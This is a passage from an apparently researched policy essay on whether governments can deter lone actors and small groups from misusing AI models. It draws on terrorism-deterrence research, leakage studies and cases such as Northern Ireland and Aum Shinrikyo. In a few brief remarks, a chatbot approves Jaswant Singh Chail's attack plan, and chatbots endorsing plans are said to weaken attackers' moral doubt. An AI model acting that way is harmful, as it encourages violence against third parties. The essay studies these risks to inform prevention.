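The first condition fails most clearly. MAIM requires the United States to watch a limited number of Chinese projects, and critics doubt that it can do even that. Police looking for dangerous home users would have far more people to sort through. Suppose a million people run capable models privately and ten of them are planning attacks. A detection method that identified nine of the ten and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would leave police with nine people planning attacks and about 1,000 innocent people.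 These figures are invented, and the assumed detection method is probably too good, because outsiders cannot detect a model running on a disconnected computer.

Governments can't follow Biddle's recommendation to fit a threat to its target's fears when they don't know who the target is. Criminal law sets the same penalties for everyone, whether or not they fear prison.

Investigators can trace the harm more easily than the model. They usually identify a suspect after a bombing or stabbing, whatever software the attacker used, but often can't for online fraud or sexual images made at home. Even when police find the offender, MIRI's requirement about the line is hard to meet, because asking a model about chemistry or network security is usually lawful and many honest people do it. The attack itself may be the first visible act that is clearly criminal.

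Most people have something to lose, and they bear the loss more directly than a government does. Biddle describes the political scientist Robert Pape's finding that leaders under aerial bombardment are often willing to let their populations bear the suffering, while a convicted fraudster serves the sentence in person. The clearest exceptions are attackers who expect to die.

The fourth condition contrasts most sharply with the Cold War. Everyone knew that the United States could destroy Soviet cities, but not whether it would risk its own to protect Paris. Prosecutors take no comparable risk by jailing a hacker, and courts send people to prison every day. A home user has little reason to doubt that the state would punish them, but good reason to doubt that it could find them. The state can reduce that second doubt by improving detection, but not by imposing harsher sentences.

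Whether a person weighs the consequences depends on the person and the crime. A government has officials who can object to a reckless plan, but a lone user may discuss a plan only with a chatbot, which may respond with approval, as Jaswant Singh Chail's did. Schelling remarks that a threat of damage won't work against an unmanned vehicle. Similarly, a threat can't deter an AI agent left running on a private machine, so the threat has to reach the owner before the agent starts.

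Assurance that restraint will be safe is initially easier to give to an individual than to a state. A government that expects a surprise attack may strike first because restraint no longer seems to protect it, whereas people who commit no crime can usually expect the police to leave them alone. This assurance weakens once someone has broken the law while preparing an attack, since they may face prison even if they stop. Lighter treatment for people who stop would restore some of the incentive to do so. German law, for example, doesn't punish an attempt that the offender voluntarily abandons, though it can still punish other crimes committed in the process.

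Dealing with many individuals gives governments better evidence of whether deterrence works. Strategists have only a handful of nuclear crises to study and can't tell why a particular attack didn't happen. Criminologists can compare thousands of offences before and after a change in policing or the law. This lets them estimate whether a threat deterred anyone, even though they can't identify who.

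### A small group that depends on suppliers

A small group with its own hardware is almost as hard to find as a lone user, although its members must communicate and any of them could inform on the others. The difference is larger when the group needs outsiders, for example to rent a server for a large model, buy chemicals or move money through a payment firm.

Indirect deterrence relies on the fact that suppliers meet the conditions much better than their customers do. A hosting company has a registered address, assets, records and lawyers who read new legislation, so a government can tell it what the law requires, check whether it complied and fine it if it didn't.

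A supplier can do only so much. A host may know who paid for a server but not what the customer is doing on it, especially if it rents out bare machines and never sees the requests. Customers can also move to a host in a country that won't cooperate, or use a weaker model that runs at home. The maker of an open model is easy to identify, but if it is based abroad, a government may have to pressure the maker's home state.

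Schelling's point about assurance applies to suppliers too. If a court would hold a hosting company liable whether or not it had checked its customers, the threat of liability would give it no reason to pay for checks. The company might leave the business, which would also cut off legitimate users. A law that shields companies from liability if they take specified precautions gives them a reason to do so.

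## What has research on deterring terrorists found?

Governments faced many of the same obstacles after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the enemy was al-Qaeda rather than a state. President George W. Bush said in his 2002 security strategy that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists. Research since then suggests that governments can influence some terrorist groups, often by threatening something other than the attackers' lives. However, harsh punishment has sometimes been followed by more violence, and several of the more promising methods depend on the group having leaders, supporters or territory.

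### Three objections and the replies

In an article published in the winter of 2005–06, Trager and Zagorcheva answered three common objections to the idea that terrorists can be deterred. The objections are that terrorists are irrational, so they don't weigh what they could lose against what they could gain; that they are willing to die for their cause, so no punishment frightens them; and that they have no "return address", so a government doesn't know where to retaliate.

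Trager and Zagorcheva respond to the objection that terrorists are irrational by arguing that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose the methods that serve them best. Deterrence doesn't require perfect reasoning, only that costs and benefits have enough influence on the decision. They allow that this claim about groups may not hold for every member, so it gives less reason to expect deterrence to work on a person acting alone.

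They argue that although terrorists often have no known address, states can find members of most groups by spending enough on the search. A state can also damage a group's prospects without finding anyone, for example by sending aid to the government the group is fighting or by blocking its fundraising. The threat of capture can deter less committed people even when capture isn't certain, just as the police deter some burglars without catching all of them.

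Trager and Zagorcheva consider terrorists' commitment to their cause the most serious obstacle to deterrence. They propose threatening the cause instead of the person, because someone who would die for an independent homeland may still avoid an act that makes independence less likely. The threat must come with an offer, such as staying out of a local conflict, and there must be some outcome that both sides prefer to an all-out fight. If the two sides want exactly opposite things, no bargain is possible. The group may then hold back only while it prepares a larger attack, so a year without attacks can be misleading. Trager and Zagorcheva believe that few groups have goals so opposed to their adversary's, and that from the American point of view only parts of al-Qaeda do.

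A bargain can also limit violence without ending it. In 1996 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, agreed to stop attacking targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Fighting continued in southern Lebanon. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally held, but Israel and Hezbollah went to war in the summer of 2006, months after the article appeared.

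### Deterring one group from helping another

Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a Muslim separatist group in the southern Philippines. It had let al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah, the network behind the 2002 Bali bombing, train fighters in its camps. In 2000 the Philippine army overran the MILF's main base, but the group kept fighting.

After the September 2001 attacks, the American and Philippine governments threatened to add the MILF to the American list of terrorist organisations, which would have restricted its fundraising abroad. The Philippine government was also negotiating with the group over greater autonomy for Muslim areas, so the MILF could gain by cooperating. In November 2002 it promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence about Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group known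 for kidnapping.

The American and Philippine governments used force against Abu Sayyaf itself. In the first half of 2002, about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers killed several hundred of its members. Most of its leaders survived, moved to another island and resumed bombing. Two of the three hostages the operation was meant to rescue died.

The MILF is a useful test because it had already helped al-Qaeda, so researchers know it was willing to, but it is only one case. The American ambassador's public warning that the MILF's region could lose $30 million in aid came in 2003, too late to explain the promise of November 2002. Trager and Zagorcheva also cite an October 2003 press report that described Jemaah Islamiah as still working with the MILF, so the break may not have been complete.

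The bargain depended on the MILF having leaders who could make a promise and order fighters to keep it, territory from which it could exclude other groups, and a goal the government could partly grant.

A government can't easily make such an offer to a group it is trying to destroy, a problem that political scientist Alex Wilner calls the "defeat-deter paradox". *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) distinguishes destroying a group from deterring it. Killing a group's fighters isn't deterrence, but a state at war with a group may still deter it from acquiring chemical or biological weapons. To do so, the state must hold back some of the harm it could inflict, so that the group would be worse off if it acquired them.

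### Threatening the people around the attacker

*Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002), a study from the American research organisation RAND, considered deterrence too narrow for the fight against al-Qaeda and preferred to speak of influence. Davis and Jenkins described a terrorist movement as a system of leaders, lieutenants, financiers, suppliers, foot soldiers, religious figures and sympathetic members of the public. A businessman who sends money can lose his company, reputation and freedom, even though a suicide bomber may have nothing left to lose. They recommended putting at risk whatever terrorists value, and credibly threatening force against any state or group that helps terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction.

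Financiers are often hard to find before an attack, but a large attack can justify tracing the money. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that deterrence gives governments a reason to pursue a financier even when the case alone isn't worth the expense, because other financiers will notice.

Indirect deterrence can also work through a state sponsor. In Sin's example, the United States tells Iran that it will hold Iran responsible if Hezbollah attacks American interests, and expects Iran to restrain Hezbollah. The method fails if the third party lacks influence over the attacker or doesn't fear the threat.

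A family can also be the third party. Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, cite a study of the Israeli army's demolition of Palestinian homes, which found that suicide attacks fell after the army destroyed the homes of bombers' families but rose sharply after demolitions unrelated to any particular bomber. An ordinary criminal court could not impose such a penalty on an offender's relatives.

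Threats may also work better early on. The planning for the September 2001 attacks took about five years, and at the beginning nobody involved could be confident of success. Suppose a plotter values a successful attack at 100 units, an invented figure, and prison at a loss of 200. If success looks 80% likely on the last day, the threat of prison deters the plotter only if the perceived chance of punishment exceeds 40%. At the start, when success looks 10% likely, a chance of just over 5% is enough. (The calculation leaves out the cost of trying and any value in the attempt itself.)

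However, Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that early steps are often the hardest to detect. Courts also punish preparation less severely than murder, so the figure for punishment would be lower than 200. If a chatbot persuaded a beginner that success was 30% likely, the chance of punishment needed to deter them would triple to 15%.

### Denial and loss of legitimacy

States can also deter terrorists by protecting targets and refusing to make concessions. Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because buildings elsewhere were better protected. Some analysts concluded that protecting buildings only moves attacks to other places. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that the defences had pushed terrorists towards targets they valued less, which reduces what terrorism can achieve. However, people in the less protected buildings may not benefit. Dugan and Chenoweth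 cite research that found a similar shift after airports installed metal detectors, with fewer hijackings but more hostage-taking of other kinds.

Sin also counts resilience as a form of denial. If a city can treat the injured and restore services quickly, an attack achieves less, so planning one is less attractive.

Deterrence by delegitimisation, which Sin traces to Wilner's 2011 work, targets a group's reputation. Armed groups need recruits, money and places to hide, and they lose these if their community comes to see the violence as shameful. Dugan and Chenoweth give the example of ASALA, an Armenian terrorist group whose attacks fell quickly after it lost the support of Armenians living abroad.

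Governments may be poorly placed to deter terrorists by threatening or denouncing them. In *Verbal attacks on terrorist groups increase violence against civilians*, Iliev, Bet Younadam and Kinne (2024) analysed daily records of exchanges between foreign governments and the Islamic State group (ISIS) from 2014 to 2020. Governments' threats, demands and denunciations didn't deter the group, and its attacks on civilians became more frequent. ISIS wanted to be seen as the enemy of those governments, so their condemnation may have helped its reputation. The study therefore provides little evidence about criticism from a cleric or former fighter whom the group's supporters respect.

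### What works without an organisation

The table applies these methods to a lone actor and a small group. The judgements are inferences from how each method works, since most of the research concerns larger organisations.

| Method | What it relies on | Lone actor | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening the cause | leaders who can make and enforce a bargain | very weak | weak |
| Threatening financiers or state sponsors | outside money, shelter or weapons | weak | depends on its suppliers |
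| Punishing the attacker | a chance of being caught and something to lose | possible | possible |
| Acting early | preparation that others can see | weak | stronger, since members must communicate |
| Denial | a belief that the attack will fail | possible | possible |
| Delegitimisation | an audience whose opinion matters | possible | possible |

Threatening a lone actor's political cause gives the state little leverage, even if the actor cares deeply about it. Suppose a government warned that any attack by an animal rights extremist would delay a new animal welfare law. Most activists would have a reason to discourage violence, but none could promise that a stranger would comply. The extremist might also expect one attack to barely affect the law. Carrying out the threat would punish peaceful campaigners for something they couldn't control.

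Indirect deterrence still has some force against a lone actor who depends on suppliers. It is much weaker when the supplier is the maker of an openly available AI model, because the maker can't recall published weights. A threat against the maker can influence only what it publishes next, or how.

Delegitimisation may deter more people than the other approaches because someone who plans alone can still want approval. An attacker who writes a manifesto expects readers. If the forum where they hope to become a hero treats similar attackers as failures or cowards, the value of the attempt itself (*E*) falls. Outsiders, particularly governments, may struggle to change the forum's attitude, and some attackers want to be hated.

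Trager and Zagorcheva also suggest that a state with limited resources can deter several groups by promising to concentrate on whichever proves most dangerous. Each group then has a reason to be slightly less violent than the others. Isolated individuals can't easily compare themselves with others because they don't know who the others are. People who run online forums or share altered models could make the comparison if police announced that they would first pursue whichever community openly helped people plan attacks.

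### Northern Ireland

Case studies can show how a threat might work, but not how often it does. In *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (2009), LaFree, Dugan and Korte examined six British measures against Irish republican violence between 1969 and 1992. They used a Cox proportional hazard model, which estimates how the risk of another attack changes after an event and can show whether that risk fell (deterrence) or rose (backlash).

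The risk rose after three of the measures, fell after one and didn't clearly change after two. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the three followed by more attacks were:

- internment, in which the authorities detained nearly 2,000 suspects
- a policy of treating jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals instead of political prisoners, while handing more responsibility for security to the local police
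- the shooting of three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar.

The exception was Operation Motorman in 1972, when more than 30,000 troops moved into areas that republicans had controlled. LaFree and colleagues count the fall in attacks as support for deterrence, but the troops also made it physically harder to move bombs, and the study can't separate that effect from fear of the army.

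Backlash is easy to explain in Northern Ireland, where round-ups that included innocent people angered their neighbours, some of whom then joined or sheltered the IRA. A lone actor has no such neighbours, so punishing one is less likely to produce recruits, though it could produce imitators if an online community treats the prisoner as a martyr. Mass surveillance of people who download models would be closer to internment, because it would treat a large and mostly innocent group as suspects.

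### Israel and the Palestinians

Dugan and Chenoweth asked whether rewards might work better than punishment. In terms of the decision rule, they add a reward to the side that favours holding back:

*pB + E > C + qS + rG*

*G* is the value of what the government offers people who don't attack, and *r* is the perceived chance that the government will provide it. Increasing *r* or *G* deters in the same way as increasing *q* or *S*.

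To test this, they used software to search 243,448 Reuters articles for Israeli government actions between June 1987 and December 2004. Research assistants checked the results and corrected errors in about 30% of them, leaving 6,070 actions. Dugan and Chenoweth rated each action from the Palestinian point of view, on a seven-point scale from full concessions to deadly force. Lifting a curfew counted as conciliatory and demolishing a house as repressive. They then compared the number of actions in one month with the number of Palestinian attacks in the next, using 1,208 attacks. They adjusted for attacks in the previous four months, because violence can cause both more repression and more violence.

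Israel took about 18 repressive and 7.5 conciliatory actions in an average month. Repression did not reduce attacks in any of the three periods studied. During the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, more repression was followed by significantly more attacks.

Conciliation had more complicated effects. During the Second Intifada, attacks fell steadily as conciliatory actions increased. Across the whole period, predicted attacks rose with the first few conciliatory actions and fell only after about eight in a month. Based on the published coefficients, which are rounded, that peak was about 20% above the level for a month with no conciliatory actions, and predicted attacks returned to that level at around 16 actions, more than twice the monthly average. The initial rise was not statistically significant, but the estimates give little support to the idea that a few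 gestures are enough to reduce attacks.

Alimi and Maney (2022), in *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence*, repeated part of Dugan and Chenoweth's analysis for 1987 to 1992 with declassified Israeli security records. They reasoned that a government in a conflict publicises its concessions and hides some of its repression, so news reports distort the balance between the two. With the security records, they found no support for the effect of conciliation. Their data cover only the First Intifada, where Dugan and Chenoweth's evidence was mixed, so the stronger result for the years after 2000 has not been tested this way.

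Repression sometimes works. Dugan and Chenoweth cite a study of Chechnya that found about 24% fewer insurgent attacks in the three months after indiscriminate state violence. They also cite a study of the Iranian revolution, which found that repression reduced protests at first but increased them later. If that pattern is common, a study that stops after three months will make repression look more effective than it is.

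Most conciliation in Israel was aimed at the Palestinian public, on whose support armed groups depended. A lone actor may not depend on any comparable public, so offers to individuals are more relevant. Spain pardoned imprisoned members of the Basque group ETA who publicly renounced it, and Italy gave leniency to members of the Red Brigades who helped police catch others. Similar offers could be made to someone who has joined a group planning an attack with an open model, or who has begun preparing an attack alone. Someone acting alone would have no accomplices to inform on, so only the Spanish kind of offer would apply to them.

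### Arrests and convictions

Ordinary criminal justice tools matter most for lone actors, but the evidence on them is thin. *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, a map of the available research, includes 70 studies. Twenty covered terrorism outcomes, such as the number of attacks, and none measured whether convicted terrorists offended again.

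*Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism* (Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues, 2023) studied 28 European Union member states from 2006 to 2021 and reported less terrorism after increases in arrests and convictions, but not after longer sentences. This result looked very helpful, and would have suggested that police should concentrate on catching more terrorists.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values*, tried to reproduce this result from the published data and got estimates at least 77.7% smaller. The main measure of terrorism took 292 different values in cases where the number of attacks was zero, and it tended to fall as the real attack rate rose. Wolfowicz and colleagues had also filled in missing data without saying so, and Fitzgerald estimated that only 180 of the 420 claimed observations were usable. Once the missing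 data were treated as missing, none of the effects was statistically significant after a correction for testing four hypotheses at once. The study therefore doesn't establish whether arrests deter terrorists.

*Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?* (2025) compares Canada with Sweden and reports that arrests had different effects on the risk of later violent extremism in the two countries. A policy that works in one democracy may therefore work less well in another.

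Dugan and Chenoweth argue that strategies that deter common criminals may not deter terrorists, citing Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) on airline hijackers. People who misuse AI models include both fraudsters and extremists, so evidence that a threat deters fraud would be weak evidence that it deters attackers.

### Counting attacks that didn't happen

All of these studies face a problem Biddle raised about states: an adversary that doesn't attack may never have planned to. Researchers can instead study groups already in a confrontation with a government, but those groups are unusually willing to take risks, so the findings may apply poorly to everyone else. Trager and Zagorcheva add that existing terrorist groups differ from people who might become terrorists, so a threat that fails to deter the groups could still deter those people.

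Governments also choose when to act, and they tend to crack down when violence is rising, which can make a useful measure look harmful. They may also act at the peak of a wave of violence, and the measure can then appear to have caused a decline that would have happened anyway. Adjusting for earlier attacks, as Dugan and Chenoweth did, reduces these errors but can't remove them, because a government may respond to intelligence that never appears in the data.

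Arrests also make deterrence hard to measure. If a country has 100 committed extremists, each with a 10% chance of attacking in a given year, it expects ten attacks. If police imprison 30 of them, it expects seven, though nobody has been deterred. If police imprison nobody but a credible threat lowers each person's chance to 7%, it also expects seven. Attack figures alone therefore can't show whether a fall in attacks came from deterrence or imprisonment.

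*Does Incapacitation Effectively Deter the Occurrence of Terror Attacks?* (2025) links imprisonment to fewer attacks in monthly Israeli data from 2009 to 2023 and describes this as deterrence. But prisoners can't easily carry out attacks, whether or not the threat of prison discourages anyone else, so the drop in attacks alone doesn't show that the threat worked.

The distinction between imprisoning attackers and deterring them matters for people who run AI models privately. Police must identify an attacker before they can imprison them, which is the step they find hardest, but a threat of punishment can influence people the police have never heard of. Evidence that arrests reduce violence therefore doesn't show that a threat would restrain an unidentified home user, because the arrests may work only by removing attackers. A better test would be whether people who remain free commit fewer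 attacks, but that requires an estimate of how many potential attackers there are.

Lone attacks are also too rare for the methods used in Israel and Northern Ireland. Suppose a country suffers four a year and a new policy prevents one a year. The country would have about 40 attacks in the ten years before the policy and 30 in the ten years after. Even if the policy did nothing, a gap of that size would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time. A government would need decades of stable conditions to detect a 25% reduction, and AI models change within months.

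For common offences such as drunk driving, researchers can ask people how likely they think they are to be caught and whether they would take the risk. People planning a terrorist attack are unlikely to answer such a survey honestly.

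## What do lone actors and small groups have to lose?

Researchers have studied the lives of several hundred people who carried out terrorist attacks or mass shootings. Many had few ties to other people, and some expected to die. The threat of prison does little to deter such people, though it may strongly deter a fraudster. How well threats work therefore depends on why someone wants to misuse a model.

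### Five motives

The table sorts likely misusers by motive. Its entries are inferences from the decision rule, in which a person acts if *pB + E > C + qS*.

| Motive | Typical misuse | Terms a threat can move | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | fraud, extortion | *p*, *C*, *q*, *S* | low *q*, and the crime is easy to repeat |
| Sexual gratification | making CSAM | *q*, *S* | the act is private and almost always succeeds |
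| Grievance or ideology | attacks on chosen targets | *p*, and *S* for those who hope to survive | the cause may matter more than freedom |
| Curiosity or status | hacking, removing safeguards | *q*, sometimes *S* | friends may admire an arrest |
| Wish to die or destroy | mass killing | *p* | *S* is close to zero |

People who want money are the easiest to deter in principle. Confiscation and prison threaten the comfortable life they are after, and they have no reason to attempt a scam that won't make money.

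Someone who makes abuse images on a home computer has little fear of failure, because once the software works, each image costs almost nothing and the chance of success, *p*, is close to 1. But an offender who is arrested can lose family, job and reputation before any trial begins, so the loss from being caught, *S*, is large for anyone who has those things. Deterrence is weak because the chance of being caught, *q*, is low. It rises mainly when offenders trade images, buy custom models or use a website rather than working only on their own computers.

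A person who breaks into a network to see whether they can, or to impress friends, gets most of the reward from the attempt itself (*E*). They may never have thought about prosecution, so a simple warning could raise *q* from almost nothing.

Many people have more than one motive. Lawfare describes Desmond Holly, a 16-year-old who shot and seriously wounded two students at his school and then killed himself. He had praised far-right terrorists and engaged with the language of "incels", an online subculture of men resentful of women, but neither ideology seemed to be the main reason for the attack. Since 2025, American prosecutors have called such people "nihilistic violent extremists". A campaign against one ideology would probably not have reached Holly, and the threat of prison could not have mattered much to someone who meant to die.

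### Ties to other people

A 2019 FBI study examined 52 lone offenders who carried out terrorist attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015. According to the news site HSToday, all were men, and nearly three-quarters had never married or were divorced or separated. More than half were neither working nor studying. A third had children, but only six of the 52 had children in their care in the year before the attack.

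These percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison group. *The Base Rate Study* compares lone-actor terrorists with a sample of 2,108 people from the general population. The terrorists were more likely to be unemployed and to have been in prison, and less likely to have children.

Attackers also differ in how many social ties they have to lose. *The psychological and behavioral effects of social isolation on mass shooters* (Lankford and Silva, 2025) covers all 123 people who committed public mass shootings in the United States from 2000 to 2024. The 56 whom the researchers classed as socially isolated were more often single (88% against 54%) and childless (84% against 63%) than the others. They were also more than twice as likely to want fame, and they killed 9.5 people on average, compared with 6.5 for the others. The data can't show that isolation caused these differences, but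 they suggest that the shooters with the least to lose also killed the most people on average.

A government can't use these traits to find future attackers, because so many harmless people are single, childless and out of work. The FBI found no meaningful demographic profile. In *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)*, McBride, Strayer and colleagues (2025) used life histories to group 319 people who carried out domestic terrorist attacks in the United States from 2001 to 2020, and they found no distinct profile either. But 61.5% of the attackers had been in contact with police, mental health workers, teachers or similar professionals before the attack.

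### Planning and leakage

In *Lone-actor terrorism*, a review of the research, Gill concludes that attacks are rarely sudden, though this may be changing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites data on 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates. Only about 5% took less than a day to plan, while a quarter took 20 days or less and another quarter took more than nine months. Over weeks of planning, a person may reconsider, or other people may notice.

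Other people often notice, because attackers tell them, which researchers call leakage. The best-known figures come from *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014), a study of 119 lone actors. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) summarises its results on leakage. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of leakage among mass shooters, covering 170 people in the United States from 1966 to 2019.

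| Sample | What others learned beforehand | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues: 119 lone actors | family or friends knew of the intent to engage in terrorism | 64% |
| Gill and colleagues: same sample | someone knew details of the preparation | 58% |
| FBI: 52 lone attackers | someone knew of the planning or preparation | about 25% |
| McBride and colleagues: 319 domestic attackers | a warning, threat or related social media post | 32% |
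| Peterson and colleagues: 170 mass shooters | an intention to do harm | 46.5% |
| Peterson and colleagues: same sample | a specific threat of a shooting | 21% |

The figures from Gill and colleagues are probably too high for completed attacks. Their sample includes people who only planned an attack, and police may have stopped some of these people because someone reported them. The FBI counted only people who carried out an attack. The samples of completed attacks suggest that between a quarter and a half of attackers let someone know beforehand, though researchers can count only the leaks that reached the public record.

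McBride and colleagues also used a broader definition that includes extremist symbols and an obsessive interest in firearms or mass violence. By that definition about 60% of attackers leaked, but many harmless people show the same signs. In their comparison of people whose attacks were lethal, only 43% of the 47 lone attackers had leaked even by this definition, compared with 54% of attackers with accomplices and 71% of mass shooters.

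People who leak their intentions seldom tell the police. Of the 79 mass shooters who leaked, two told the police and three told a mental health professional, while most of the rest told partners, colleagues, friends, relatives or classmates. The British defence think tank RUSI (2016) found that 45% of leaks by religiously inspired lone actors went to friends or family, compared with 18% for right-wing lone actors, who more often posted online. In the 31 American cases inspired by the Islamic State group that Rose and Morrison studied, offenders often expressed support for the group in public posts but tended to share their intentions and details by speaking to people they thought were sympathisers. Robert Bowers, who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018, gave his only explicit warning about a minute beforehand, according to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*.

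Leakage helps deterrence if a would-be attacker expects friends to call the police, which lowers *p* and raises *q*. But a person who expects that may just keep quiet. Peterson and colleagues warn that a badly judged response will deter people from leaking. In their data, shooters who had previously been suicidal had 3.7 times the odds of leaking, though the estimate is imprecise (plausible range 1.0 to 13.6). They read most leaks as cries for help and recommend crisis support instead of expulsion or criminal charges. They found no link between leaking and wanting fame, but the test was weak because only 12 of the 170 shooters had a clear fame motive.

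A downloaded AI model could reduce leakage, because someone who would once have asked a friend or an online forum for advice and approval can ask the model without anyone else learning of it. The samples in the table all end before 2021, so they can't show whether this is happening.

### Attackers who expect to die or want to be caught

Most mass shooters in the United States don't expect to return to ordinary life. Of the 170 whom Peterson and colleagues studied, 53 were suicidal before the attack and another 68 intended to die in it, a total of 71%. *Seasonality of Mass Shooting Events and Deaths by Suicide* cites a finding that 40.5% of those who attacked between 2000 and 2019 killed themselves or tried to, nearly double the share in the previous two decades.

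Terrorists are less often suicidal. McBride, Haney and colleagues (2024) found that 62 of 320 domestic terrorists (19%) had a history of suicidality, intended to die in the attack, or died by suicide during or just after it. About a tenth intended to die, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Suicidality Among Domestic Terrorists*. The FBI's figure of 40% is higher, but it includes anyone who had ever been suicidal before the attack. All of these studies rely on incomplete records and probably undercount suicidality. Even so, a large share of terrorists apparently expect to live, and for them prison would be a real loss.

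The gap between terrorists and mass shooters disappeared among terrorists who killed four or more people. The database contains only 13 such terrorists, so this could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, threats of punishment deter the deadliest attackers least.

An invented example shows why longer sentences don't help in such cases. Three people plan the same attack. Each values success at 100 units and the attempt itself at 5, sees a 50% chance of success, and would spend 15 units of money and effort. The expected gain is 55 for all three. They differ in what they expect afterwards:

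- One hopes to escape, sees a 60% chance of prison and counts it as a loss of 60.
- One expects to die and sees only a 5% chance of surviving to stand trial, but would hate prison just as much.
- One wants to be famous, sees a 60% chance of arrest, counts prison as a loss of only 10 and values the publicity of a trial at 40. *S* is therefore −30.

| Person | Expected loss now | If the loss from prison doubles | If the chance of success falls to 10% (gain of 15) |
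|---|---|---|---|
| Hopes to escape | 51, attempts | 87, holds back | 51, holds back |
| Expects to die | 18, attempts | 21, attempts | 18, holds back |
| Wants fame | −3, attempts | 3, attempts | −3, attempts |

Making prison ten times worse would still not deter the person who expects to die, because it would raise their expected loss only to 45. Better detection after the attack would make the fame-seeker harder to deter, because being caught guarantees publicity. Police who detect a plot early, however, prevent the attack and deny the attacker most of the fame. If nobody publicised the arrest, the fame-seeker's *S* would become 10 and the expected loss 21, which is enough to deter them if the chance of success is 10%, but not if it is 50%. Defenders would have to both make the attack harder and limit the publicity.

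Fame matters to a minority of mass shooters; Lankford and Silva counted 32 fame-seekers among the 123 they studied. Some of the 32 also expected to die. Publicity after death belongs in *B* or *E*, and a criminal sentence cannot affect it.

This limits what new criminal laws can do. *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (Fishman, 2026), by a former head of Facebook's work against terrorist groups, proposes that Congress treat deliberately fine-tuning a model to facilitate violence as evidence of premeditation. Such a law could raise *S* for people who expect to face a court, but it would not deter someone planning to die.

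### Failure, attachment and doubt

An attacker who expects to die may still fear failure, because a botched attack could leave them alive, injured, in prison and mocked by the people they hoped to impress. Of the lone offenders studied by the FBI, 79% chose places with little or no security, which is some evidence that attackers avoid hard targets. Fear of failure may therefore only shift an attack to an easier target.

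Attachment to other people may be the strongest restraint on someone who doesn't fear prison. A parent may refuse to leave a child with the shame of a mass killing. Governments can't ethically threaten that child, and most attackers had no children in their care, but relatives and friends can remind a person of the relationships an attack would destroy. Lankford and Silva recommend helping isolated people build social connections. They compared mass shooters only with one another, so their data can't show how many potential attackers friends have talked out of an attack.

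Moral doubt can limit violence even among people who have accepted some of it. McBride and colleagues found that anti-abortion extremists attacked buildings more often than they attacked people, and suggest that this is because their ideology prizes life. Threats of punishment don't create this kind of doubt. Someone the would-be attacker respects might strengthen it, and a chatbot that endorses the plan might weaken it.

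### Small groups

Accomplices add skill, money and encouragement, but any of them could give the plan away. If each member independently has a 10% chance of exposing the plan, the risk of exposure is 10% for a lone actor, 41% for a group of five and 65% for a group of ten. Real members aren't independent, because groups choose people they trust and members may watch one another. McBride and colleagues found that attackers with stronger ties to extremist groups were more likely to leak, but the ties explained only about 3% of the variation in leaking.

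The most important members of a group to deter are those it can't do without. If a group of five needs one member's laboratory training, deterring that member is enough, even if the other four are ready to die. The specialist is also quite likely to have a career, colleagues and a reason to accept an offer of leniency. If an AI model could replace the specialist, the group would no longer need the member whom a threat was most likely to influence.

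It isn't clear that groups have been more dangerous than individuals. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, cites research describing lone actors as the deadliest terrorist threat in the United States and hard to catch because they leave few traces. In the domestic terrorism database, lone attackers killed an average of 0.79 people each and group members 0.17. According to CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11*, however, lone actors are generally less capable and less destructive than organised groups. The database excludes Islamist attacks, and many of its group members were environmental or animal rights extremists, who often attacked industrial sites and laboratories. Its averages therefore reflect which groups were active in the United States more than what a determined group could do.

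### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the standard example of a non-state group that had both the desire and the resources to kill on a large scale. Its members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 and injuring thousands. Aum's attempts to use biological agents are not known to have killed anyone.

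Aum was a large group, with thousands of followers, its own buildings and members with scientific degrees. Zhang, adjusting an earlier estimate for inflation, puts the cost of its sarin programme at about $69 million. By comparison, nearly all of the 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe that Zhang cites cost less than $50,000 each.

Aum members with doubts had good reason to fear the group more than the police, which made the plan harder to expose than the group's size would suggest. Aum killed followers who tried to leave, and in 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for followers' families, along with his wife and baby son.

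By early 1995 Aum's leaders expected police raids. A Tokyo court later found that the founder, Shoko Asahara, had ordered the subway attack to disrupt the investigation. Leaders who had already committed murder could expect severe punishment whether or not they stopped, so the prospect of raids gave them a reason to act sooner. Individual members could still be persuaded to cooperate, though only after the attack. Ikuo Hayashi, a surgeon who had released sarin on one of the trains, confessed in custody and received a life sentence. Japan executed Asahara and 12 others in 2018.

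### Skill and the wish to kill

Aum was unusual because it had capable people who were willing to kill large numbers of strangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the rarity of this combination has protected the world, since people with the training to cause mass death usually have good careers and a lot to lose. The people most likely to want mass death usually lack the discipline and skill to cause it, and Amodei worries that AI will give them the skill.

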